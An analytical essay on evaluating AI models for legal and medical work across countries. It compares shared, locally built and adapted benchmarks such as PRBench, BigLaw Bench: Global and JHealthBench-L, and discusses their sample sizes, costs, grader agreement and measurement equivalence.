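A common benchmark is good for comparing models. On PRBench's full set, the best scores at release were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and on the harder half of the tasks they were 0.39 and 0.37. By early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 had the top legal score on Scale AI's leaderboard, 61.2 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, among others, at 58.8. GPT-5 Pro, one of the two leaders in 2025, scored 49.9. Muse Spark 1.3 also had the top finance score in October, 59.5, according to Scale AI's overview of its benchmarks.

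All the models answered the same kind of questions under one scoring system, so a reader can say that the best legal score rose by about 11 points in a year. Separate national benchmarks would not allow this comparison. If one model gets 70 on a German test and another gets 60 on a Japanese one, the first may be better, or the Japanese questions may be harder, or the Japanese graders stricter. Such effects can be large. Han and colleagues found that the same 28 models averaged 82.5 on British exam questions and 60.2 on Chinese ones, and they attribute the gap to the sources and formats of the questions, not to Chinese law being harder.

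A common scale may still measure the wrong thing. Several newer models score below older ones on PRBench's legal tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1, compared with 49.0 for GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.0, almost ten points below Fable 5.1. It seems unlikely that these models became that much worse at law. A rubric of this kind gives marks for each listed point an answer covers, so a model that writes more selectively may lose marks for leaving out points a client would not miss. The Claude versions also ran at different effort settings, which may also have affected their scores. Whatever the cause, it applies to every country in the benchmark, and national tests with the same kind of rubric would probably have the same problem.

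A common benchmark can still report regional results if it collects enough data. Scale AI does this on another of its rankings, SEAL Showdown, where people in more than 100 countries vote for the model they prefer. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Showdown ranks models by region, profession and age group. However, expert reviews cost more than votes from unpaid users.

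### How many tasks a national score needs

Suppose a benchmark marks each task as passed or failed, and a model passes 80% of them. The 95% margin of error on that score is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / number of tasks)

With 40 tasks, the margin is about 12 points either way, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. With ten tasks, slightly more than PRBench's average per country, the formula gives a margin of about 25 points. PRBench awards partial credit, which usually makes scores vary less from task to task, but not by enough to make a sample of ten reliable.

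Comparing two jurisdictions takes many more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose researchers want to detect a gap of 5 points, and want an 80% chance of finding it if it exists. For pass rates of about 80%, the number of separate tasks they need in each jurisdiction is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection, and 0.16 is the variance of a single task's result (0.8 × 0.2).

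Researchers can reduce this number by writing each set of facts once and asking about it under both Delaware and UK law, much as *CrossLex* (2026) pairs the same neutral facts with each jurisdiction's rules. A complicated set of facts is then hard under both laws, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the researchers subtract one result from the other. If the results within pairs correlate at 0.5, the number needed falls by half, from 1,000 unrelated questions for each jurisdiction to about 500 pairs. If the results do not correlate, pairing does not reduce the number.

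Having experts grade this many tasks is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a professional took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's deliverable on GDPval, and they valued that time at $86. The table shows what it would cost, at that rate, to review every task once in ten jurisdictions.

| Tasks per jurisdiction | Margin on each score at 80% | Cost per model, ten jurisdictions |
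|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±12 points | $34,400 |
| 100 | ±8 points | $86,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | $215,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | $860,000 |

The last row represents about 18,000 hours of work, or roughly nine years for one person working full time. It covers a single model, which developers may replace within months. If every task received nine verdicts per model, as on GDPval, the total cost would be $7.7 million. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that the $86 figure is based on median wages and probably understates what such experienced people cost. However, GDPval's deliverables are long, and chat answers like those PRBench collects would take less time to mark.

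Automated graders would cost a fraction of what human experts do. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only slightly less often than two experts agree with each other. But a grader biased towards one country's law could produce a gap between jurisdictions where none exists, or hide a real one, and adding more tasks would not correct the error.

For the same $86,000, a developer can buy either one score from 1,000 pooled tasks, accurate to within 2.5 points, or ten national scores, each accurate to within 8. The single score is better for judging whether this year's model improves on last year's. Comparing the national scores would also produce false positives. Ten jurisdictions make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would show a statistically significant gap by chance even if the model were equally good everywhere.

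This arithmetic is a good reason not to chase small national differences, but it is a weaker argument against looking for large ones. A model that passes 85% of tasks in nine jurisdictions and 35% in the tenth averages 80%, and that pooled score hides the failure. About 80 tasks in each jurisdiction, rather than 1,000, are enough to detect a drop from 80% to 60% with the same 80% chance, at a cost of about $69,000 for ten jurisdictions.

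### One country's benchmark under a general name

Critics of common benchmarks argue that a benchmark such as GDPval is really an American test, and that calling it a measure of real-world work makes American practice the standard for everyone else.

One reply is that a national scope is not a defect if the builders declare it, as Patwardhan and colleagues do in the first lines of the GDPval paper. Leaving out French law does not make a German bar exam a bad one, and an American employer needs to know how models do American work. However, readers tend to miss the declared scope. The paper's title refers to "real-world economically valuable tasks" without naming a country, and people who see only a win rate in a chart will not learn where the work came from. Publishers could easily fix this by printing the scope next to the score.

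A second reply is that a test from one country may still pick the right model for another. Han and colleagues' results support this for models that are far apart in ability. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check it for models that are closer together. In that study, 26 models interviewed a simulated client and wrote a legal memo, with the same design and scoring for 264 cases under Chinese law and 197 under US law. The main ranking averages the two halves, and there is a separate ranking for Chinese law, so the US scores can be calculated by subtraction.

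The three leading OpenAI models rank in the same order under both laws, but the order changes further down. On legal reasoning, scored from 0 to 1, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 scores 0.500 under Chinese law and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.438. Under US law, Claude leads by about 0.43 to 0.35. The Chinese and US halves also differ in language and in the kinds of cases, so the difference in law may not fully explain the reversal.

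A benchmark that covers many countries may not test the same thing in each. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which builds its tasks from court registries, warns that the same task name can hide different legal tasks and that the mix of court levels in its samples varies by jurisdiction. A gap between a model's scores in two countries could therefore come from the courts sampled rather than the model.

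The objection is therefore stronger for a buyer choosing between two good models than for someone comparing models of very different ability. In Zhang and colleagues' combined ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.433 and Kimi-K2.6 scores 0.424. A law firm in Shanghai that relied on that average would choose Claude, even though Kimi is better on Chinese law.

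## The case for benchmarks built by local experts

People who want separate national benchmarks would tell the Shanghai firm to use a test that Chinese lawyers built. They argue that an outsider can look up a rule, but only people who practise in a place know which questions clients bring, which sources a court has to follow and what a competent colleague would accept. A New York lawyer writing a test on German takeover law can easily find section 33, but she is less likely to know which scholarly commentaries German judges take seriously, or whether a partner in Frankfurt would let her model answer go out to a client.

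The choice of question matters most to this argument, because naming the jurisdiction doesn't fix a badly chosen question. Poison pills, for example, are a standard topic for American boards, but a German lawyer writing a good test of takeover law would probably ask about something else, such as domination agreements. These contracts let a buyer give the target's management binding instructions after a takeover, and Delaware has no close equivalent. A benchmark that started from Delaware questions and asked for each country's answer would miss these agreements, and a model could do well on all the benchmark's German questions while being little use to a German firm.

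### BigLaw Bench: Global

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and companies' legal departments, has tried to put this view into practice. Its own legal research team designed the tasks for the original BigLaw Bench, released in 2024, based on the time entries in which lawyers record billable work. Leading models' scores on that benchmark rose from about 60% to about 90%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). The models still failed some tasks because they could not recall or apply a particular legal principle, as Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2026) explains, and legal principles are the part of a task most likely to differ between countries.

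On 18 February 2026 Harvey announced BigLaw Bench: Global, which added tasks for the UK, Australia and Spain and more than doubled the size of the public-facing benchmark. Harvey built the tasks with Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with data written by experts. For this work, Harvey selected more than two dozen experienced legal practitioners based on their legal expertise and their ability to work well with AI data.

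The tasks fall into six types: drafting, analysing a long document, comparing two documents, researching public sources, answering questions from a large set of documents, and extracting items such as contract clauses into structured data. Harvey based these types on what its customers find useful or hope to find useful. The local lawyers could choose tasks within these types that they considered valuable in their own jurisdiction. Harvey's in-house legal researchers then reviewed each lawyer's choice of tasks and data for quality and for fit with its customers' practice areas.

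Harvey has published one sample task per country. In the British one, a chief strategy officer sells shares before the company announces that a drug trial has failed. The model must advise on criminal prosecution, civil enforcement by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and whether cooperating would help. In the United States, the securities regulator brings civil cases and the Department of Justice prosecutes. The FCA can do both, so a client who cooperates with it in a civil case is talking to a body that could also prosecute them.

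In the Spanish task, the personnel directors of six rival technology companies agree to cap salaries and not to poach one another's staff, and one of them proudly describes the deal in a media interview. The model must write a memo on how the law classifies the agreement and what fines the competition authority, the CNMC, could impose. The main risk in Spain is an administrative fine, but an American lawyer might think first of criminal charges, because US prosecutors have treated such agreements as crimes.

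The Australian task concerns an infrastructure fund, backed by sovereign wealth funds and a state pension, that wants to buy 20.5% of a waste-to-energy project during a turbine replacement. The model must work out from several documents whether the deal needs approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB). Australian law has a general threshold of 20% but stricter ones for investors linked to foreign governments, so the fund's backers may matter more than the exact size of the stake. Australian lawyers also say "FIRB approval", although the Treasurer makes the decision on the board's advice. A foreign grader who took points off an answer for naming the Treasurer would be penalising the more accurate wording.

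An outsider could have looked up any of these rules, but would have been less likely to think of the turbine. The samples therefore support the claim that local lawyers write different questions. Harvey designed its recruitment to produce such questions by looking for experts in each country its benchmark covers, which GDPval did not do. But two dozen lawyers spread evenly over three countries would be only eight in each, or one or two for each type of task. With so few, it's hard to distinguish Spanish practice from the preferences of one lawyer in Madrid.

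Harvey's announcement gave no scores by country. Nine days earlier, Harvey had promised updated results for all major models in the coming months, broken down by benchmark, but no country scores appear to have followed. It also wrote that models can struggle more in more localised settings, and attributed this to separate research that it did not present. The announcement is therefore a useful account of how to build a local benchmark, but not evidence that models do worse in Spain.

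Both companies also sell into this market. Mercor supplies the expert data, and Harvey had customers in more than 60 countries in February 2026. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reported that Harvey had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue by September. If law firms believe that general models fail outside the United States, a specialist product with local data becomes easier to sell. Publishing the country scores would let customers check whether general models do fail there.

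Harvey has said that it will add more countries and extend its Arena test, which records lawyers' preferences, to them. Its other new benchmarks have focused on types of legal work. The next extension, BLB: Research, uses problems in US case law, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 and modelled it on how large law firms assign and review work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, according to LawSites (2026).

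Results on the Legal Agent Benchmark suggest that a few local criteria could matter a lot when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria in the version run by Artificial Analysis (2026), but it met every criterion on only 14.2% of the tasks.

### What local examiners notice

Academic researchers have taken local standards from a cheaper source, the exams that a profession already uses to decide who may practise. In India, only an Advocate-on-Record may file a case or act for a party in the Supreme Court, and lawyers qualify as one by passing the court's own exam. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on three papers from the 2023 exam. Five Advocates-on-Record marked the models' answers and those of that year's top candidate without knowing which were which. Their rubric followed the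 official style and covered the application of law, the choice of authorities and the court's forms and procedure.

None of the five graders gave any model a higher total than the human. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 203 points over the three exam papers, compared with 228 for the human. It was level on professional ethics but 13 points behind on Supreme Court practice and procedure and 12 behind on leading cases. The same model had outscored the top human candidates, on average, in all four of the multiple-choice exams that Juvekar and colleagues also used. A fourth paper, on drafting, was not scored. In a pilot, an examiner called Gemini's draft "not evaluable" because it broke so many of the court's formal requirements, such as those for the list of parties, the relief requested and the affidavits. A foreign lawyer might have thought the draft was decent legal writing.

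The five advocates' marks for the same human script on practice and procedure ranged from 69 to 98, a spread more than twice the average gap between Gemini and the human. Yet all five put the human ahead on that paper, one of them by only half a point. A small national panel may therefore rank models more reliably than it scores them.

In Poland, an official committee marked judgments written by AI models. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models under the same time limits and let them search statutes and past rulings, which human candidates could not do. The committee applied its usual criteria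 and failed all three models, giving each 0 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions.

Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same judgments. It gave each model 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, even though Bielik, a Polish model, had relied on article 107(3) of the procurement law, which restricts additions to a bidder's documents. The correct answer depended on article 107(2), under which the buyer should have asked the bidder for its missing documents. Committee members admitted that the AI judgments had at first looked sound to them too.

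The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, because secrecy rules for the exam made blind marking impossible. Its members said the work was so far below the human candidates' that this made no difference. The wording of the rubric may also explain part of the gap, because one broad criterion, worth 30 points, covered whether the judgment used the right law. If a separate criterion had required the judgment to cite article 107(2), GPT-4o would probably have detected that Bielik's did not.

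Local and automated graders also disagreed in Bangladesh. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) used questions that people had posted in a Facebook group for legal help. Three licensed lawyers, each with at least five years in practice, marked 20 sample answers together to align their standards. They then scored four models' answers to 50 questions for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity, without knowing which model had written each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answers.

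| Test | Model | Local experts | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, out of 100 | GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| | Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |
| Bangladesh, out of 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.25 | 3.61 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 3.38 | 3.18 |

The automated grader was far too generous in Poland and stricter than the lawyers in Bangladesh, so a developer could not correct its scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. In both countries it also ranked a different model first than the lawyers did. Its top model in Bangladesh came from Google, which also made the grader, although the lead was too small to be statistically significant. The lawyers and the grader disagreed most there about completeness, for which the lawyers gave GPT-4.1 Mini 4.33 and the grader gave it 2.94. The prompt had limited answers to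 five sentences, and practising lawyers may know better what a short answer to a member of the public can leave out.

This matters for larger collections, where it is too expensive to have an expert read every answer. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), for instance, built *LEXam* from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. They used language models to mark the long-form answers and checked the models' judgements against those of human experts.

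None of these studies included graders from another country. The studies in Poland and Bangladesh show that local experts notice things that language models of 2024 and 2025 missed, but a good lawyer from Prague or Kolkata might have noticed most of them too. The models tested on the exams are also well behind today's, so their marks are out of date.

A further Indian study shows why local sources matter and why being local is not enough. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, gave five chatbots from early 2024 and a lawyer with one year's experience the same consumer dispute, about insects in a drink. Fifty advanced law students graded the work blind. They rated the best chatbots at least as highly as the lawyer for summarising the case, drafting the complaint, advising the client and writing a judgment. The exception was legal research,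 where every case the chatbots cited either did not exist or did not apply. A grader needs access to Indian case law to detect these errors.

However, the students marked the lawyer down for brevity, while Juvekar and colleagues' advocates complained about digressions that they called "slop". Both groups were trained in Indian law. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a benchmark that uses students in place of practitioners could reward the long answers that practitioners dislike.

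### When Spain scores lower than the UK

If experts in each country choose their own tasks, a lower score in one of them may only mean that its tasks are harder. Suppose a model passes 90% of routine tasks and 60% of difficult ones, in the UK and Spain alike. British experts make 80% of their tasks routine, and Spanish experts only 40%. The model's scores are then

UK: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

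Spain: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

The whole 12-point gap comes from the choice of tasks, which can also hide a real weakness. Suppose the model passes only 85% of routine tasks and 55% of difficult ones in Spain, but 90% of the Spanish tasks are routine, compared with half of the British ones. It then scores 82% in Spain and 75% in the UK, even though it does worse in Spain on both kinds of task. These scores lack measurement equivalence, test designers' term for when equal scores on two national versions of a test mean equal ability.

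The choice of subject can greatly affect a model's score even within one legal system. Hemrajani cites a 2023 study from Hong Kong in which ChatGPT did well in jurisprudence and international tax law but got an F in both company law and employment law. A Hong Kong benchmark full of tax questions would have made that model look far more capable than one full of company law questions. Harvey's three samples also come from different fields (market abuse, cartels and foreign investment), and their descriptions don't show which is hardest.

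Supporters of local benchmarks can reply that their scores are for use within a country. That reply is sufficient for a firm in Madrid choosing which model to buy, because a hard set of Spanish tasks is hard for every model. Even a change in the ranking of models between countries can be informative. Harder tasks tend to lower every model's score, so difficulty alone would not put a different model on top unless one of the models performs better on difficult work.

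The reply does not help a firm that wants to know whether the best model is good enough, because 72% on tasks of unknown difficulty could be excellent or poor. It also falls short of Harvey's own aim of consistent performance wherever its customers work. Harvey's announcement refers to "the same core legal tasks across jurisdictions", but scores that are meaningful only within one country cannot show whether a model performs consistently across countries.

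Asking local lawyers to do the tasks as well would help. If Spanish lawyers averaged 75% on the Spanish tasks and British lawyers 87% on the British ones, a model that scored 72% and 84% would be three points behind the professionals in both places. This comparison assumes that the two groups of lawyers are equally good, and testing them adds to the cost. It also matters a great deal which people the model is compared with. In the two Indian studies, Juvekar and colleagues compared their models with the top candidate in a demanding exam, whereas Hemrajani used a lawyer one year into the job, so "worse than a human" and "as good as a human" refer to very different people.

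Harvey's six shared task types are a partial remedy. If the company published scores for each type, readcould give each type the same weight in every country, which would remove differences in the mix of types, but tasks within a type would still differ. Harvey's drafting category includes everything from legal memos to contracts, and its Spanish sample requires a research memo, which another team might have classed as research. *Multi-Legal-Bench* warned of the same problem with tasks taken from court registries.

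The review by Harvey's researchers does less to make the scores comparable. The reviewers read the tasks from all three countries, so they are well placed to notice if one set is much harder. But Harvey describes the review as a check on quality and on fit with its customers' work, and does not mention matching difficulty. To match difficulty, the reviewers might have to ask Spanish lawyers to replace tasks the lawyers consider important with easier ones, which would make the benchmark less useful in Spain.

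## The case for adapting a shared benchmark, and how it fared in Japan

A third group would adapt an existing benchmark, keeping its situations and most of its marking scheme and changing only what depends on the country. In the poison pill example, the bidder, the price and the directors' question could stay the same in Delaware and the UK, while local experts rewrote the criterion on whether the board may act without a shareholder vote.

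In an adapted benchmark, local experts correct the criteria, so a model doesn't lose points for applying the right country's law. Because both versions start from the same facts, a gap in scores between Spain and the UK is less likely to be due only to Spanish lawyers picking harder tasks. Adapting a benchmark should also cost less than building a new one, since the experts don't have to invent the situations or decide from scratch what a good answer covers.

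New criteria may also make the test harder or easier. Designers of health questionnaires and school tests have dealt with this problem for decades, and their methods are the best guide to what an adapted benchmark can and can't show.

### Measurement equivalence

*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against using human tests on AI, states the condition for measurement equivalence formally. In simplified notation, it is

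F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

Test-takers with the same ability should have the same probability of getting each score, whichever country's version they take. If they don't, comparing the two countries' scores is not valid.

Hambleton, in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, describes an adaptation that went wrong. Translators of an international mathematics test in one country simplified the wording by about one school grade. The mathematics was unchanged, but the items became easier for students in that country than for students elsewhere who were equally good at mathematics, so comparisons with that country were no longer meaningful.

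A simple model of test answers, the Rasch model, puts a number on such a difference:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If harder wording raises the difficulty by 1 on this scale, the same student's chance falls to 27%.

Health researchers face this problem when they take a questionnaire to a new country. *Guidelines for the Process of Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Self-Report Measures* (Beaton, Bombardier and colleagues, 2000) lists four things for a committee to check. First, the words should mean the same in both versions. Second, idioms such as "feeling downhearted and blue" need a local counterpart. Third, the questions should ask about things people do or experience locally. "Do you have difficulty eating with a fork?" is a poor test of hand function where people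 don't eat with forks, so the committee should replace the fork with a similar everyday task. Fourth, the concepts should match. They may not match in a question about seeing one's family if "family" means parents and children in one country and three generations of relatives in another.

The procedure from Beaton and colleagues uses two translators, one who knows the subject and one who doesn't, then two more who translate the result back without seeing the original. A committee settles any differences, and 30 to 40 people from the new country try the questionnaire and explain what they took each question to mean. Beaton and colleagues warn that an item can still be harder in the new country because people there live differently, so they recommend statistical checks on the finished version. Four of the 18 guidelines in the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and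 Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) likewise cover confirmation, meaning evidence that the adapted test works as intended.

Hambleton also says that adapting a test may be the only option for someone who wants to compare countries, but writing a new one may be easier and more relevant for someone who doesn't. By that rule, the firm in Madrid that only wants to pick a model for Spanish work has little need for an adapted test, while a company that promises the same quality in every country needs one.

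### What translation leaves in place

AI researchers have mostly translated benchmarks without adapting them, and even the translations are not equivalent. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about a hundred models on two translated benchmarks, one on school mathematics and one on general knowledge. They used the questions whose difficulty changed least across languages as anchors, to account for some languages being harder overall. Then they checked whether each remaining question had become harder or easier relative to English.

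On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general knowledge questions had shifted significantly. Swahili had the highest rate on general knowledge, at 69%. Across both benchmarks, a shift changed a model's chance of answering the question correctly by roughly 22 percentage points on average. The rates may be lower for today's leading models, because all the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and a small model's weak Swahili could cause some shifts even where the translation is perfect. The order of difficulty changed less in science and medicine than in the other subjects, which include law.

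Better translation helps with only part of this. *HealMed* (2026) had two bilingual medical experts check and correct each machine-translated question in eight languages. On its multiple-choice and text classification tasks, the corrections moved scores by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai, and by less in the languages with more training data. Some scores went up and others down, so a developer can't assume that machine translation always lowers a model's score. But the experts were correcting language, and even a perfectly translated question can assume the wrong health system.

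Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured in *Global MMLU* how often such assumptions occur in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions that includes US law and US accounting. Annotators read 2,850 of its questions and found that 28% needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% needed knowledge of North America or Europe. The rankings of 14 models moved more on the culturally sensitive questions, with an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 on the others. Part of that difference may be noise, since the sensitive set is much smaller, and it also contains far more humanities questions.

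Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two sets separately. This is a light form of adaptation, because it shows a Japanese reader which part of the score to distrust but doesn't supply Japanese questions to replace that part.

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, built HealthBench-BR from scratch, although its name suggests an adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench. They had GPT-5.2 write 1,780 statements from 178 official Brazilian guidelines, and made half the statements false by changing one detail, such as a dose. The strongest general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 79.3% of the test statements correctly, while a much smaller model that the team had trained on rewritten versions of the guidelines reached 83.9%. Guessing would score about 50%, so these figures can't be compared with HealthBench scores. HealthBench-BR belongs with the national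 benchmarks, although a model wrote the statements instead of local experts.

### HealthBench and the first Japanese study

HealthBench is the best test of the middle view, because a Japanese team has translated and localised it. OpenAI released it in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The rubrics have 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. An automated grader decides whether the model's last reply meets each criterion, and the scoring works as it did for the dividend memo.

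HealthBench is more international than GDPval because its writers come from 60 countries, but each criterion can still be specific to one country. One may be based on an American drug label and another on a Brazilian ambulance number. An answer to a Japanese user would then have to satisfy a mixture of foreign health systems.

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, machine-translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and left the criteria in English. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.479 on the original to 0.446. One of its answers to a patient with diabetes recommended fish, tofu and natto as protein sources, but failed a criterion that listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

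The team then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge how much of the benchmark suited Japan. It labelled 82.1% of the conversations directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. One criterion that did not fit concerned short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid available only on prescription in Japan.

The 39.1% counts whole rubrics, not individual criteria. There are 5,000 labels, one per conversation, and 48,562 criteria. Under the prompt in the paper's appendix, Gemini gives a single label covering all of a conversation's criteria, so a rubric with nine suitable criteria and one foreign one could count as needing adjustment.

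As a rough calculation, suppose each rubric has ten criteria, each criterion has the same independent chance of suiting Japan, and one misfit is enough to change the label. If 39.1% of rubrics pass, that chance is the tenth root of 0.391, or about 0.91. The finding could therefore mean that only about 9% of criteria did not suit Japan, though the true share may be higher because misfits probably cluster in the same rubrics. The labels are also weak evidence because no medical expert checked them, and the count omits 45 of the 5,000 conversations.

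### Building JHealthBench-L

In November 2026 much of the same team, now joined by physicians and the company Ubie, published a localised version. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes how they produced it in four stages.

The team first used GPT-5.5 to translate the conversations and criteria into Japanese, and kept this version as a baseline. They then selected 300 candidates across 15 medical specialties from the conversations with patients and other lay users. The model had marked most of these conversations as needing changes for Japan.

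GPT-5.5 then used web search to draft a localised version. It labelled each criterion for translation, editing (replacing a drug or an institution) or adaptation (rebuilding the content), and cited Japanese sources such as government agencies, medical societies and package inserts. The team did not let it change the points or delete, merge or add criteria.

The third label exists because replacing a name can make a criterion worse. In a pilot case about an Italian cough syrup, one criterion penalised a wrong statement about the ingredients. The Japanese syrup contains different ingredients, so substituting its name would have made the criterion penalise a true statement.

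Next, five specialist physicians reviewed 80 of the 300 cases. For each criterion, they could accept the model's draft, return to the plain translation, write their own text or delete the criterion, and they could also change the points. They accepted the draft for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4%.

Two other physicians then reviewed each case independently, without knowing whether each text came from the translation, the model or the specialist. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria. They objected to 14.1% of those where the specialist had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% of the accepted drafts. A group centred on the physician co-authors settled the objections. It dropped one case, a request to translate English into French, because nothing in it could be localised, leaving 79 cases and 1,022 criteria.

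The high approval rates don't show that the model could have done the job alone, because the reviewers saw its drafts only after a specialist had filtered them. A specialist given a fluent draft may also accept something they would not have written. The model tended to add conditions and seldom removed anything. Physicians had to decide which criteria were redundant and how many points each deserved.

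Localising the cases was fairly cheap. The team budgeted an hour of physicians' time per case and paid about 860,000 yen for all 80. At the same rates, localising all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take about 5,000 hours and 54 million yen. GDPval's experts needed well over an hour to review a single deliverable and have to repeat that for every new model, whereas a localised case needs new work only when medical practice or the health system changes.

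### Scores, rankings and verdicts

Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the translated and the localised version, with three answers to each conversation. The average score rose from 0.424 to 0.451, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.049). Leading commercial models gained the most, with Claude Opus 5.5 up by 0.078, while four models scored slightly lower.

To compare the two rankings, the team used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and asks whether both versions put the same one ahead:

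tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 18 models make 153 pairs, of which 139 were in the same order in both rankings and 14 had swapped, so tau is (139 − 14)/153, or 0.817. The top two models and the bottom three kept their places.

The swaps could still affect which model a buyer chooses. Weblab-MedLLM, a model trained on synthetic data from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams, led GPT-6.1-Sol by 0.517 to 0.497 under the translated criteria but trailed it by 0.510 to 0.574 under the localised ones. Localisation therefore doesn't automatically favour local models. In this case, the translated criteria had understated how well a foreign model handled Japanese questions.

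Individual verdicts changed much more than the rankings did. The team measured this on the 44 cases in which the conversation was the same in both versions, so that it could mark the same answers twice. On criteria with identical text and points, the verdict changed 7.3% of the time, because the automated grader isn't perfectly consistent. On criteria that the localisers had modified, it changed 17.7% of the time. If the grader is equally inconsistent on both, about ten in every hundred verdicts on the modified criteria changed because of the new text. On criteria whose content the model had rebuilt for Japan, the verdict changed 25.5% of the time.

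These figures come from an automated grader, Qwen3.8-27B. Its grades agreed well with the physicians' final verdicts on the localised criteria, but the physicians had not marked answers against the translated criteria, so its accuracy on those is partly assumed. A second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave almost the same average shift on nine of the models.

### The chest-pain case

One of the 44 cases is a conversation about acute chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to use #7119, a telephone line for advice on urgent symptoms. This is sound advice in Japan. The response scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the localised ones.

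Only four of the 25 verdicts differed. The one worth the most, at 9 points, concerned calling an ambulance. The translated version required the Brazilian emergency numbers 191, 192 or 193, and none of the 54 answers (three from each of the 18 models) met that requirement. The localised version required 119, and 48 of the 54 gave it. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. The translated rubric also took points off for not telling the user to take aspirin.

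The case also explains why the rankings moved so little. Suppose a rubric has a maximum of 60 points, and under correct criteria one model earns 48 points and another earns 39, so they score 0.80 and 0.65. If a mistaken criterion takes 9 points from both, they score 0.65 and 0.50. The order and the gap stay the same, but the better model now has the score the weaker one should have had. A mistaken criterion changes the order only if some models meet it and others don't. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. On the 44 cases with unchanged conversations, the mean score rose by only 0.018, which could be due to chance.

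Someone who only wants to know which of two very different models is better can therefore often use a translated benchmark. A hospital deciding whether any model is good enough can't rely on one, because scores of 0.51 and 0.84 would lead to different decisions. The errors are most dangerous in training. Hisada and colleagues note that developers increasingly use rubrics to reward models. A model rewarded under the translated rubric would learn to give people in Japan a Brazilian telephone number.

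An overall average can also hide local progress. The Swallow models are Qwen3 models trained further on Japanese text. For one of the 32-billion-parameter versions, the extra training raised the share of Japan-specific criteria met by 7.6 percentage points. The share of all criteria met rose by only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Localisation and repair

Some improvements in the Japanese version fixed existing faults in HealthBench rather than localising it. About a third of the 67 items that the reviewers flagged had such faults. In a case about postpartum depression, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting a split or skipped dose of an antidepressant, while another deducted 10 for recommending it without advice to consult the psychiatrist first. Another rubric deducted 8 points for telling the user to stay on the line with the emergency dispatcher. One criterion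 broke off mid-sentence, after "Uses heavily technical terms like."

Such criteria are as wrong in Brazil or the United States as in Japan. A critic of localisation could therefore argue that the changed verdicts show only that HealthBench needed correcting. To test this, Hisada and colleagues had two language models sort the changes by reason.

| Reason for the change | Criteria |
|---|---|
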